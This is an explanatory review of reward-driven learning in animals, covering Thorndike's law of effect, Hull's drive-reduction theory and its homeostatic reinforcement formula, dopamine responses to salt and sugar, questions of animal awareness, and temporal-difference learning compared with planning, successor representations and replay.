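# Reward-driven learning in animals: need signals, habits, planning and conscious awareness

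## What reward learning, need, planning and awareness mean

In reward-driven learning, an animal comes to repeat actions that have brought it something it needed or sought, such as food, water or warmth. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, mostly in hungry or thirsty animals working for food or drink. Their results bear on how brains assign value, how habits form and when an animal plans. Researchers still disagree about whether any of this depends on conscious experience.

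The standard case is a hungry rat in a small chamber with a lever on the far wall. The rat wanders about, happens to lean on the lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. After enough repetitions, the rat walks straight to the lever and presses it.

Three questions about this rat are easily confused. The first is what makes the pellet a reward. A pebble would not have had the same effect, and a pellet would have had less effect on a rat that had just eaten its fill. The second is what the rat has learned. It may have learned that presses produce pellets, or only to press when it sees the lever. The third is whether the rat had to feel hungry, enjoy the food or notice the connection between pressing and food to learn. Two researchers can agree about why food rewards a hungry rat and still disagree about what the rat has learned, and both can leave open whether it felt anything.

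### Reinforcement and the law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how animals learn by trial and error to escape from puzzle boxes. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he gave the classic explanation of how rewards change behaviour, which he called the law of effect. An animal makes several responses to the same situation. If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows one of them, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and is more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and more satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

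Reinforcement, the strengthening half of this law, is a change that makes an action more likely because of what followed it. A rat that presses a lever more today only because it is hungrier has not undergone reinforcement. Thorndike put hunger and fatigue among the temporary changes in an animal and learning among the lasting ones. He also rejected the idea that needing a certain behaviour helps to create it. On his account, a difficulty such as hunger acts only as a stimulus. It may start the rat moving, but it does not direct it to the lever. The animal responds with whatever its inheritance and past learning supply, and relief then strengthens the response that happened to bring it.

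Thorndike's principle depends on what "satisfaction" means. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as "one which the animal does nothing to avoid", and which it often acts to attain and preserve. An observer can apply that test without any view about the animal's feelings. Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain had earlier made the less cautious claim that pleasure itself fixes successful movements in place. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, described Thorndike's principle as a law of "effect, not affect".

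The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux reads the law differently. He writes that in its original form, conscious pleasure and pain stamped in associations, and that Thorndike later recanted (LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*). The everyday meaning of "satisfaction" suggests this reading, but the 1911 definition neither requires conscious feeling nor excludes it, since an animal might enjoy a state that it seeks and keeps.

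Thorndike guessed that satisfaction has its basis in neurons. He proposed that a neuron keeps connections that favour its other life processes, such as taking in food, and weakens those that hinder them. "The learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones," he wrote. The physiology was speculative, but it let him explain why animals, including people, readily repeat things that harm them, such as overeating and getting drunk. Food typically satisfies a hungry animal, but what satisfies an animal is not necessarily what benefits it, and only observation can establish what satisfies it.

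That reliance on observation opens the law to a charge of circularity. If the only evidence that pellets satisfy the rat is that it presses more, then satisfaction cannot explain why it presses more. Postman thought the charge was a little unfair but the danger was real, and he asked for a way to identify a satisfier before the learning experiment begins. Thorndike's later version of the law made the problem worse because it relied on an "O.K. reaction", an unknown response of neurons that confirms a connection and does not depend on sensory pleasure. Nobody could measure this reaction, so the only way to detect it was to find that learning had occurred.

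Clark Hull's theory of the 1940s tied reinforcement to the reduction of bodily needs, which gives experimenters something they can check independently, such as how long a rat has gone without food. O. H. Mowrer went further and declared satisfaction, pleasure and the reduction of drive strictly equivalent. No measurement of food deprivation can support his added assumption that the rat feels the change as pleasant.

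### Needs, values, plans and habits

A need signal is a bodily or neural signal that some regulated quantity, such as energy, water or salt, is off target. Drive, as used here, is a single measure of how far the body as a whole is from its target state. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists instead thought of drive as an unpleasant state that pushed an animal to act until eating or drinking removed it (Berridge, 2018, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*). This report's definition of drive includes how far a rat's energy reserves have fallen, but not whether hunger is unpleasant to the rat.

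From its first few pellets, the rat may learn a stored value, which is a running record of how well pressing this lever has turned out. The record is only a quantity and does not include the fact that the good result was food. Researchers call learning such values from experienced rewards model-free learning, because the animal needs no model of what its actions lead to.

Alternatively, the rat may plan. It knows that a press produces a pellet, and it presses because it is hungry and a pellet is worth having now. This is model-based learning, which means choosing by working out what each action leads to and what that result is currently worth. Planning helps when needs change. If the rat wakes up thirsty and well fed, it can tell at once that a lever for dry pellets is the wrong lever, whereas a rat with only a stored value lacks the information to tell. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020),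 in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, describe the simpler kind of learning as linking a cue to the value of a reward, and the more demanding kind as linking it to both the value and the identity of the reward.

A goal-directed action depends on knowing its outcome and on what that outcome is worth now. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, say the action must change both when its causal link to the outcome changes and when the outcome's value changes. A habit is an action that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's present value. The usual test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make the food unwanted and then see whether the rat still presses the lever when no food is given. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that a rat pressing from habit carries on even though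 it would reject the food if offered it. Bouton considers the law of effect a reasonable account of how habits might form, but it cannot be a complete theory of learned action because rats also act for outcomes they currently want.

Habit and goal-directed action are classifications of behaviour, while stored values and plans are hypotheses about the process that produces it. Many writers, including Paul and colleagues, equate habits with stored values and goal-directed actions with plans, but these categories match only loosely. Thorndike's second law, the law of exercise, holds that repetition alone strengthens a response. If he was right, a rat could acquire a habit of pressing a lever without any stored value behind it.

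None of these terms implies consciousness, although some ordinary phrases for them seem to. Bouton describes habits as actions performed without the goal "in mind", and he puts that phrase in quotation marks himself. Saying that a rat represents the pellet means that information about the pellet helps determine what the rat does. The claim that the rat also pictures the pellet, or looks forward to it, needs separate evidence.

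A sub-task is a step, or a group of steps, within a longer task, such as the walk to the lever before the press. The walk itself earns no food, and the pellet arrives only after it is over. Thorndike illustrated the effect of delay by imagining four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He judged that a cat would learn the first fastest and would almost certainly never learn the last. A walk of a few seconds is a much milder case, but it raises the same problem of how an early step gets credit for a later reward. Reaching the lever might acquire a stored value of its own, or the walk might be part of a plan or a habit set off by the sight of the chamber, and the explanation for the walk may differ from the explanation for the press.

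### Five things a learner might be aware of

The question of whether the rat learns "with awareness" is ambiguous, because the rat might be aware of at least five things. The first is the cue, which here is the sight of the lever or a light that signals when the lever works. The second is the bodily need, which a person would describe as feeling hungry. The third is the outcome, meaning the arrival and taste of the pellet, and the fourth is the rule that pressing brings pellets. The fifth is how good the outcome feels. A felt judgement that something is good or bad is a conscious evaluation, which involves more than detecting that food has arrived.

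At least in people, one of these can occur without the others. Bodies constantly monitor blood pressure, blood glucose and the activity of the gut, and Paul and colleagues point out that much of this sensing never produces a conscious sensation. A need signal can therefore be active when the person feels no need. In experiments with masked cues, which are pictures that viewers report not seeing, the viewers are unaware of the cue but aware of nearly everything else, usually including what they can win and what the experimenter has asked them to do.

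People can also work for a reward without consciously enjoying it. Berridge cites research in which people addicted to cocaine, under some conditions, worked for infusions of the drug and chose them over salt water even when the dose was too low to produce any feeling they could report. Since these people had used cocaine before, the result tells us more about what keeps someone working for a reward than about how they first learn to. Berridge puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because he uses them for reactions that need not be conscious. A rat that licks its lips at a sweet taste shows "liking" in this sense, whether or not it has a pleasant experience.

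Awareness of the rule is the hardest to define, partly because noticing can mean so little. Thorndike held that a cat learns less from pushing a button with its nose if it is mainly occupied with clawing at an opening. He called this a matter of attention, by which he meant the act the animal was chiefly engaged in, something an observer can judge. Attention in this sense requires much less than understanding what the button does.

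In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of whether fish feel pain, Mason and Lavery (2022) argue that anyone who claims that a learned action does or does not need awareness has to check separately for awareness of the task, of the signals, and of the reward and its emotional significance. Only studies that vary awareness of the reward or punishment itself can show whether feeling plays a part. Evidence that people can respond to a picture they do not see does not establish whether they could learn from a reward they do not feel.

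### Experience, report and animals that cannot speak

Even once we specify what an animal is aware of, "aware" has two meanings. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, the experience itself, from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and the rational control of action. In the rat's case, access would mean that it can use information about the pellet to guide its choices flexibly. Phenomenal consciousness would mean that the pellet tastes like something to the rat. These are different concepts, but they can still occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* entry compares them to fever and influenza, which can each occur without the other, though a fever is still evidence of flu. It remains unsettled how good access is as evidence of experience. Mason and Lavery note that some theorists hold that there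 is no experience without access, while others hold that there can be access without experience.

Researchers who study people rely on what they report, and reporting is one way a person can use an experience. People may forget an experience before anyone asks about it, or give sincere but mistaken explanations of their choices. They also set their own standard for saying "I noticed nothing". The review *New methods, old questions* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people compared pressures on a finger and rated their awareness from 0 to 3. They reported no awareness of a difference but still judged it correctly more often than expected by chance. Researchers who go by what people say count this as unconscious perception. Others treat any above-chance success as a sign of awareness, so they conclude that the people were aware of the difference.

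Awareness is even harder to study in rats than in people. LeDoux observes that people can respond to a conscious perception verbally or nonverbally, but to an unconscious one only nonverbally. Because all of a rat's responses are nonverbal, researchers cannot tell from a lever press whether it was conscious. Most experiments on reward learning in animals therefore count presses, licks and choices, or record from brain cells, and do not try to measure awareness.

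The claim that an animal learned "without awareness" is therefore an inference, usually based on finding the same kind of learning where experience seems absent: in people who report noticing nothing, in animals under anaesthetic, or in a spinal cord cut off from the brain. Mason and Lavery argue that a response found in such cases is poor evidence of feeling in any other case. The argument is sound if experience really is absent in those cases, but it shows only that the response does not require feeling. An intact rat making the same response may still feel something.

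Some experimenters have tried to get closer to a self-report by training rats to press one lever when they had an alcohol hangover and another when they did not. According to Mason and Lavery, these rats also chose the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their daily clock, as though the states felt alike. But the rats might have discriminated between states without feeling anything, much as people can guess correctly about things they do not consciously see. Mason and Lavery suggest penalizing wrong answers and letting the animal opt out, so that it has a reason to respond only when it is sure.

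The review *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024) describes another method, which Ben-Haim and colleagues used with rhesus monkeys. A square appeared on one side of a screen, and then a target that earned a reward appeared on the other. When the square stayed for 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to use it and found the target faster than with no square. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. The experimenters took this reversal as a sign that the monkeys consciously perceived the longer cue. If they were right, the experiment measured the monkeys' awareness of the cue, but not their awareness of the reward or its goodness.

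LeDoux argues that claims about animal consciousness still rest more on intuition and belief than on data. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain about other people's feelings either, and that demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025), in *Evaluating animal consciousness*, also argue that animal feelings can be studied scientifically. Berridge is right that certainty is the wrong standard, but a rat pressing a lever is still not reporting a feeling. The rat's faster pressing is good evidence of reinforcement, but the rat could enjoy every pellet or feel nothing. Paul and colleagues leave open an intermediate possibility, in which simple reinforcement can occur without feeling but goal-directed learning needs felt emotion to connect what a reward is with how much it is worth.

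## Theory: how a bodily need can set the size of a reward

Clark Hull argued that a food pellet rewards a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry. In his theory, a shortage of food, water or warmth raises drive, and whatever the animal did just before drive fell becomes more likely in future. A pellet is not very rewarding to a rat that has just eaten because the rat has little drive left to reduce. Keramati and Gutkin, who later tried to repair the theory, write in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) that it dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

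### Rewards that met no need

Hull's theory has trouble explaining why animals prefer saccharin to water, a preference noted by Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018) in *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of bodily needs and dopamine. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no calories, so it cannot reduce a shortage of energy. Food delivered directly into a vein does reduce the shortage, but Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that animals do not find it rewarding. The theory also has trouble explaining why a light that predicts food can become rewarding, since the light itself provides no nourishment.

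A more dramatic counterexample came from electrical stimulation of the brain. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, the psychologist James Olds recalled discovering the effect in the early 1950s, after placing a wire in a rat's brain in or near the hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate hunger, thirst and temperature. Each time the rat entered one corner of its enclosure, he switched on a current for about half a second, and the rat kept coming back to that corner. Olds and Peter Milner then gave rats a lever that turned the current on. At a quarter to a third of the brain sites they tested, rats pressed the lever steadily, from once every ten seconds where the effect was mild to more than twice a second where it was strongest.

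Colleagues suggested two other explanations for the lever pressing. The current might excite the rats, so that they hit a large lever in a small box by accident. Alternatively, each burst might leave an irritation, like a mosquito bite, that the next burst relieved, so pressing would reduce a drive after all. Maze tests gave evidence against both. Rats ran to a goal where they received only stimulation, and they made fewer errors from trial to trial, which excitement alone would not explain. They also ran without errors 24 hours after the last burst, when any irritation should have gone.

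The current could even override real needs. To reach the lever, rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated four times the shock that hungry rats will tolerate to reach food. Rats that had only 45 minutes a day to eat almost gave up food when they could stimulate their brains, and they would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. Some of the most rewarding sites were in an area where stimulation also made rats eat voraciously, so the rats may have been working to make themselves hungry.

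Olds called these sites pleasure centres, but he measured running, lever pressing and tolerance of shock. His results refute the claim that every reward reduces a bodily need. They do not show that needs are irrelevant to ordinary rewards, because a current in the brain may reproduce some late effect of food without changing the state of the body.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin kept Hull's central idea and gave it a formula. Take the quantities that the body regulates, such as glucose, water and temperature, and measure how far each one is from its target. Drive, D, combines these deviations (d₁, d₂ and so on) into one number:

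D = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply drive grows. When both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance from the target, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, state in a review of the theory. (The 2014 paper mistakenly gives 1 for both.) The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

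r = D(before) − D(after)

For the formula to match several known facts about animals, Keramati and Gutkin need n to be larger than m, and m to be larger than 1. Suppose n is 4 and m is 2. If only one quantity is off target, drive is then the square of the deviation. A rat that is four units short of food has a drive of 16. A meal of two units leaves it two units short, with a drive of 4, so the reward is 12. The same meal has a different value to other rats:

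| Food shortage | Water shortage | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 6.1 |

For the rat with no shortage, the meal overshoots the target by two units, which is as bad as being two units short, so the meal is a punishment. Thirst roughly halves the reward for the hungriest rat, because eating doesn't relieve the water shortage that keeps its drive high. Real needs also compete in this way. For example, Keramati and Gutkin point out that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

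Each extra unit of food adds less reward than the one before. For a rat four units short of food and not thirsty, a meal of four units is worth 16, only a third more than a meal of two, which is worth 12. A meal of six overshoots the need and is also worth 12. The rat should also avoid gambles, since a certain meal of two units is worth 12, while an even chance of four units or nothing is worth 8 on average.

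These results depend on the exponents. If drive were straight-line distance, a two-unit meal would give a reward of 2 to any rat that was not thirsty and was at least two units short of food, however hungry it was. Keramati and Gutkin chose their condition on n and m partly because rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, so agreement with that fact is not independent evidence for the theory. A better test is the prediction that reward rises and then falls as the meal gets larger. In simpler models, which multiply the size of the meal by the size of the need, reward keeps rising.

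### Why delay has to matter

Keramati and Gutkin showed that an animal seeking as much reward as possible over time would also keep its body close to target, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

If a rat is four units short of food and eats four units immediately, its drive falls from 16 to 0, for a reward of 16. If it instead wanders until it is five units short and then eats five units, its drive rises from 16 to 25 and then falls to 0. The wandering gives a reward of −9 and the meal gives 25, so the total is again 16. The drive in the middle cancels out because it is subtracted from one reward and added to the next. The total reward therefore depends only on the starting and final drives, however long the route. A rat that gave all rewards equal weight would have no reason to avoid coming close to starvation on the way to a meal.

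Now suppose that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Eating at once still earns 16, but wandering first earns −9 + 0.9 × 25, which is 13.5. More generally, if γ is the fraction of value that survives each step of delay, then for any route that ends at the target:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive along the route

The rat cannot change its starting drive, so the route that earns the most reward also keeps discounted drive lowest. In this sense, seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same goal.

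The proof is correct, but it follows from defining reward as a change in drive. The same algebra works for many other formulas for D, so the proof is not evidence that animals use this one. Keramati and Gutkin also present the proof as a reason why animals should discount the future, but this argument is weaker. If an animal were instead punished at every moment in proportion to its current drive, it would have good reason to eat early even without discounting.

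### Acting before the need arrives

Animals often act before they are short of anything, which Hull's theory could not explain. For example, Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1980 experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers their body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The rats cooled markedly on the first day, but the effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

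When the cue appears, the rat's temperature is still normal, so warming up moves it away from the target. According to Hull, a response that increases drive should not be reinforced. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an artificial rat sees the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing, and the alcohol follows an hour later either way. The reward for each choice is the discounted sum of the changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Warming up increases drive slightly at first but prevents a larger deviation later, so the artificial rats learn to choose it. If the alcohol then fails to arrive, they overheat, as the real rats did.

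The simulation shows that rewards based on drive can teach an animal to prepare for a need. However, the artificial rat starts with a warming response, which the simulation treats as a choice, like pressing a lever. In real rats, warming may be a reflex that the cue comes to trigger by association, without any reward. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals should be able to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for heat when a cue signals that cold is coming. Testing that prediction would be more informative.

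### Taste as a forecast

Digestion is slow, and Thorndike had seen that a long delay between an action and its reward makes learning difficult. If a pellet became rewarding only once its energy reached the blood, the rat would have done many other things since pressing the lever. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and smell give the animal an immediate estimate of what the food will do for its body. The reward depends on this estimate rather than on what the food really contains, which determines how the state of the body changes. The estimate might be inherited, learned or both.

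This would explain why saccharin is rewarding and food infused into a vein is not. Saccharin's sweetness makes the animal overestimate how much it will reduce drive, so the animal is rewarded for a reduction that doesn't happen. Food infused into a vein isn't tasted, so the estimated reduction is zero and there is no reward.

An experiment that McFarland published in 1969 supports the idea that reward and satiety can occur separately. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that received water by mouth switched to the yellow key, then slowed down as their thirst eased. Those that received it in the stomach never switched. Yet when McFarland varied how much water came by each route, the point at which animals stopped depended only on the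 total. Water therefore relieved thirst by either route, but reinforced pecking only when it passed through the mouth.

If animals learn from experience, though, saccharin should lose some of its appeal as they discover that it does not feed them, and some evidence supports this. Hsu and colleagues report that animals prefer sucrose to saccharin even when the two are equally sweet, and are more inclined to press a lever for it. In rats, a cue for sucrose also triggers the release of more dopamine than a cue for saccharin. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists think carries a reward prediction error, a signal that things have turned out better or worse than expected. The difference in dopamine release was largest when the rats received sucrose and saccharin on alternate days, which gave them a chance to learn what each did to their bodies.

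The theory does not specify how long an animal should go on overestimating saccharin. Unless experimenters can measure the estimate separately, a theorist can attribute any persistent appetite to a mistaken estimate, which makes the explanation circular again. Taste also cannot be the whole explanation, because animals learn to prefer flavours paired with nutrients that go straight to the stomach.

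For very tasty foods, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward that does not depend on need. A bonus of 6 would turn the well-fed rat's reward of −4 into +2, and the rat would keep eating. This plausibly describes overeating, but it means that need is not the only source of reward. Brain self-stimulation is even harder to explain with this theory, because it brings no regulated quantity closer to its target and has no taste for the rat to misjudge. The electric current may imitate a learning signal that food normally produces, but Keramati and Gutkin's simulations do not test this.

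### Salt, dopamine and the state of the body

Salt is a good test of the theory because rats can find it either rewarding or aversive. They normally avoid strong salt solutions, but they drink them eagerly after a drug has made them lose sodium, even if they have never been short of sodium before. Cone and colleagues, in work that Hsu and colleagues review, infused strong salt solution into rats' mouths and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in motivation. Dopamine rose in sodium-depleted rats but not in rats with normal sodium levels or rats that had recovered from depletion. Unlike a model that gives salt a fixed reward, the drive formula can explain this difference, because the same salt brings a depleted rat closer to its target sodium level but pushes the other rats above theirs.

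Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, found an even closer match when they recorded from dopamine cells in six rats. When the rats tasted salt, the cells' activity dropped below baseline if sodium levels were normal but rose sharply after sodium loss. The response to sugar water became somewhat smaller after sodium loss, as the formula predicts when a second need is present, although the rats licked for sugar water as much as before.

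In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested the theory by comparing simulated rats with real ones. Every 15 seconds, the simulated rats chose one of two salt solutions or drank nothing. The researchers first tuned the model to the choices of real sodium-depleted rats, which took only about a tenth of their fluid from a potassium chloride solution when sodium chloride was also available. They then compared the simulated rats' reward prediction errors with dopamine recordings from real rats. Over ten infusions of sodium chloride, both signals were smaller in the last five than in the first five. Both were strong for sodium chloride and for lithium chloride, which tastes similar but does not replace lost sodium. Potassium chloride produced no dopamine response in the real rats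 and no positive error in the simulated ones.

This is encouraging but modest support. The researchers assumed that rats cannot at first tell lithium from sodium by taste. They also rescaled both signals before comparing them, so they tested only relative sizes, with data from five or six rats at a time. A model with a fixed reward would also predict a weaker signal in later infusions, because the rat would come to expect the salt. Duriez and colleagues more boldly predict that depleted rats offered only lithium chloride will soon learn that it does not help and stop drinking it. That result would be hard to interpret because lithium can make rats ill, which the model does not account for.

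The theory may also have trouble explaining how rats respond to cues that predict salt. Cone and colleagues trained some rats to expect salt after a cue while they were salt-depleted and others while they were not, then tested them in both states. The cue raised dopamine only in rats that were depleted during both training and testing. Duriez and colleagues think their theory probably covers this result, but they did not simulate it. Whether it does depends on how rats store the cue's value. A single value learned during depletion should still have raised dopamine after the rats recovered, so separate values for each bodily state would fit the result better.

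*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020), however, discusses another experiment that does not fit separate values. Fish learned to find food in one arm of a maze when hungry and in the other arm when nearly full. Later they preferred the arm they had learned about when hungry, even when they were full. Fish with strictly separate values should have had no such preference, since they had never found food in that arm while full.

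Van Swieten and Bogacz propose that an animal multiplies both the reward it gets and the reward it expects by its current need. Under this rule, animals learn little when need is low, and a cue has little effect once the need has passed. In simulations, a fuller version of the rule reproduced both the rats' dopamine responses and the fishes' choices. The related model in *Reward Bases* keeps a separate value for each type of reward and weights each one by current need, so the weight for salt becomes negative when the animal has too much. But behaviour does not always follow the dopamine pattern. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) tests its model against work in which a salt cue became attractive as soon as rats lost sodium.

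It is also unclear how the brain turns a shortage of sodium into drinking. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, sodium-depleted rats drank as much salt solution as before, although they drank less water. The rats were already familiar with the solution and did not have to work for it, so the experiment did not test whether dopamine helps rats learn to work for salt. But something other than dopamine's action in that region must be able to make them drink it. Duriez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to observe drive in the brain.

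Sugar fits the formula less well than salt. Hsu and colleagues report that sugar pellets cause a modest release of dopamine even in rats with unlimited food, and a larger one in hungry rats. Hunger changes the size of the response, as the theory predicts. But if the well-fed rats were at their target, the formula gives the pellets no positive value unless it includes the extra bonus for taste.

### Other rewards and artificial agents

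Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, which excludes novelty and company. Yoshida and colleagues apply the idea more widely. They cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus regulate social contact much as they regulate bodily needs, and they suggest that people may treat financial goals as targets too. A need for company can at least be tested, because experimenters can isolate an animal and predict what it will then work for. Without such tests, the theory would explain nothing, because a theorist could invent a target for anything an animal seeks.

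Yoshida and colleagues also review artificial agents that learn from falls in drive. In simulations, such agents learn to move their whole bodies because they have to reach food, and engineers have also tried the method in a real robot. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated an agent that could either eat food or pass it to a partner with no food of its own. The agent rarely shared when only its own energy affected its drive, even if it could observe that its partner was low on energy. When the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, it learned to share.

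## Theory: learned values compared with planning

Theories of need explain how large a reward is, but not how the reward changes the animal's next choice. The animal might rely on stored values, or it might plan. The two methods can produce the same behaviour while nothing changes, so they are easiest to tell apart when a food loses its value or a path closes.

### Updating a stored value

Imagine a maze with two arms, where the left arm holds food worth 4 to the rat and the right arm holds food worth 1. The rat keeps a stored value, V, for each arm and corrects it after each visit. The correction depends on the reward prediction error, δ, which is the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before:

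δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

As before, γ is the fraction of value that survives each step of delay. The rat multiplies the error by a learning rate, α, and adds the result to the old value:

new V(now) = old V(now) + αδ

Researchers call this temporal-difference learning because it compares predictions made at different times. The computer scientist Richard Sutton published the first formal results on it in 1988.

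In this maze the trip ends when the rat eats, so there is no next value to add. If the left arm's value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first visit produces an error of 4 and raises the value to 2. The second visit produces an error of 2 and raises it to 3, and the third raises it to 3.5. If the right arm's value has already settled at 1, a rat that always picks the arm with the higher value will go left.

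Now an experimenter feeds the rat the left arm's food in a different cage and then makes the rat ill, so that the food becomes worthless to it. The left arm's stored value is still 3.5, because it changes only when the rat visits that arm. The rat goes left, gets a reward of 0, and lowers the value to 1.75. That is still more than the right arm's value of 1, so the rat goes left again and lowers the value to 0.875. After that, it prefers the right arm. A higher learning rate could reduce the two wasted visits to one, but the rat would still need that one visit to lower the value.

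On longer routes, the γV(next) term gives early steps credit for a later reward. Suppose the rat must walk down a corridor to reach the left food, and there is no discounting. On the first trip, the value of the food box rises to 2, but the corridor stays at 0 because the box was still worth 0 when the rat reached it. After the second trip the corridor is worth 1 and the box 3, and after the third they are worth 2 and 3.5. The rat doesn't have to remember the whole walk when it eats. But the effect of a change in reward, whether an increase or a decrease, spreads back only one step per trip.

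### Planning with a map

A rat that plans stores where each action leads and what each outcome is worth. When it reaches a junction, it can choose in five steps:

1. For each available action, look up the place it leads to.
2. Repeat this from each new place until every route reaches an outcome.
3. Look up what each outcome is worth now.
4. Work backwards, keeping the value of the best option at each junction.
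5. Take the action that begins the best route.

In symbols, the value of a place s is the best that any action a can achieve from there:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability that the action leads to place s′. In the two-arm maze, the rat works out that left leads to food now worth 0 and right to food worth 1, so it turns right on its first trip after the illness. Planning helps only with changes the rat knows about. If the left food had gone bad without the rat's knowledge, a planning rat would waste a visit too.

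However, an immediate switch does not prove that the learner has a map. If the two arms held different types of reward, a learner that stores a separate value for each type, as in *Reward Bases*, could also switch as soon as it stopped needing one type.

Choosing by stored values takes less computation than planning, because the rat compares only one number per action, however long the route. A rat that plans ten junctions ahead, with two options at each, has 1,024 routes to compare, and at twenty junctions it has more than a million. It must also remember partial results as it searches. A planner can avoid checking every route separately by starting from the outcomes and repeatedly updating the value of every place. But Okitsu and Sakai (2026) argue in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* that this is impractical in the real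 world, where there are far too many possible situations to update.

The map need not be large. In a maze of 100 places with four moves from each, a rat could store 400 action values. If every move has one definite result, a map needs 400 entries for where the moves lead and at most 400 more for rewards. It needs 40,000 probabilities only if any move might lead to any place. The main disadvantage of planning is therefore the search it requires, and that of stored values is the extra experience needed to learn and correct them.

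### Storing predictions and replaying experience

A rat could avoid most of the search by storing where each choice usually leads, while keeping a separate record of what those places are worth. Researchers call this the successor representation. For each starting place, it contains the expected number of later visits to every other place, with more distant visits counting for less. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. If r lists the reward at each place and T holds the probability of moving from each place to each other place in one step, then the values of all the places are:

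V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

I stands for the place where the rat starts, and M is the successor representation. M contains only predictions about places, so a change in reward does not alter it. The rat only has to multiply the old predictions by the new rewards.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) point out that an animal can learn M by temporal-difference learning, using errors in expected visits instead of expected reward. This requires more memory, since a maze of 100 places needs 10,000 predictions. The method also has other limits, which they demonstrated in simulated mazes. A slightly larger version of the two-arm maze can illustrate them.

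Suppose the left corridor leads to the food worth 4. The right corridor forks, with food worth 1 on one side and an empty box on the other, and at the fork the rat has always turned towards the food. An experimenter then makes one of three changes and puts the rat down at the changed spot, so it discovers the change without running there from the start.

The successor representation works well if the left food becomes worthless. The rat still predicts that turning left leads to the left food, but that food is now worth 0, so the rat turns right.

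If a barrier blocks the left corridor, the rat learns that the place beside the barrier no longer leads to food. But its stored prediction for the start of the corridor still includes the food, so it turns left and walks into a dead end.

If the empty box now contains food worth 10, the rat should turn right and go to the box. But its prediction for the right corridor doesn't include the box, because it has never turned that way. It still values right at 1 and left at 4, so it goes left.

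Russek and colleagues considered two remedies. In one, the rat keeps a map of single steps and recalculates M whenever it has to choose. This lets the rat adjust to the barrier, but not to the food in the empty box, because it still calculates M as if it will turn the way it did before.

The other remedy is offline replay, which Sutton introduced in his Dyna method. Between trips, the rat updates its stored values using remembered moves or moves generated from a map. In the original two-arm maze, it could replay a left turn twice while resting, using the food's present worth of 0. The stored value of turning left would fall from 3.5 to 1.75 and then to 0.875, and the rat would turn right on its next trip without having to visit the left arm again. Replaying an old visit exactly, with its reward of 4, would raise the value.

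Replay can update a successor representation too. The table shows whether each method turns right on the first trip after each change:

| Method | Left food worthless | Left corridor blocked | Food worth 10 in the empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values alone | No | No | No |
| Stored values with replay | After enough replay | After enough replay | After enough replay |
| Successor representation learned from experience | Yes | No | No |
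| Successor representation recalculated from a map | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successor representation with replay | Yes | After enough replay | After enough replay |
| Full planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

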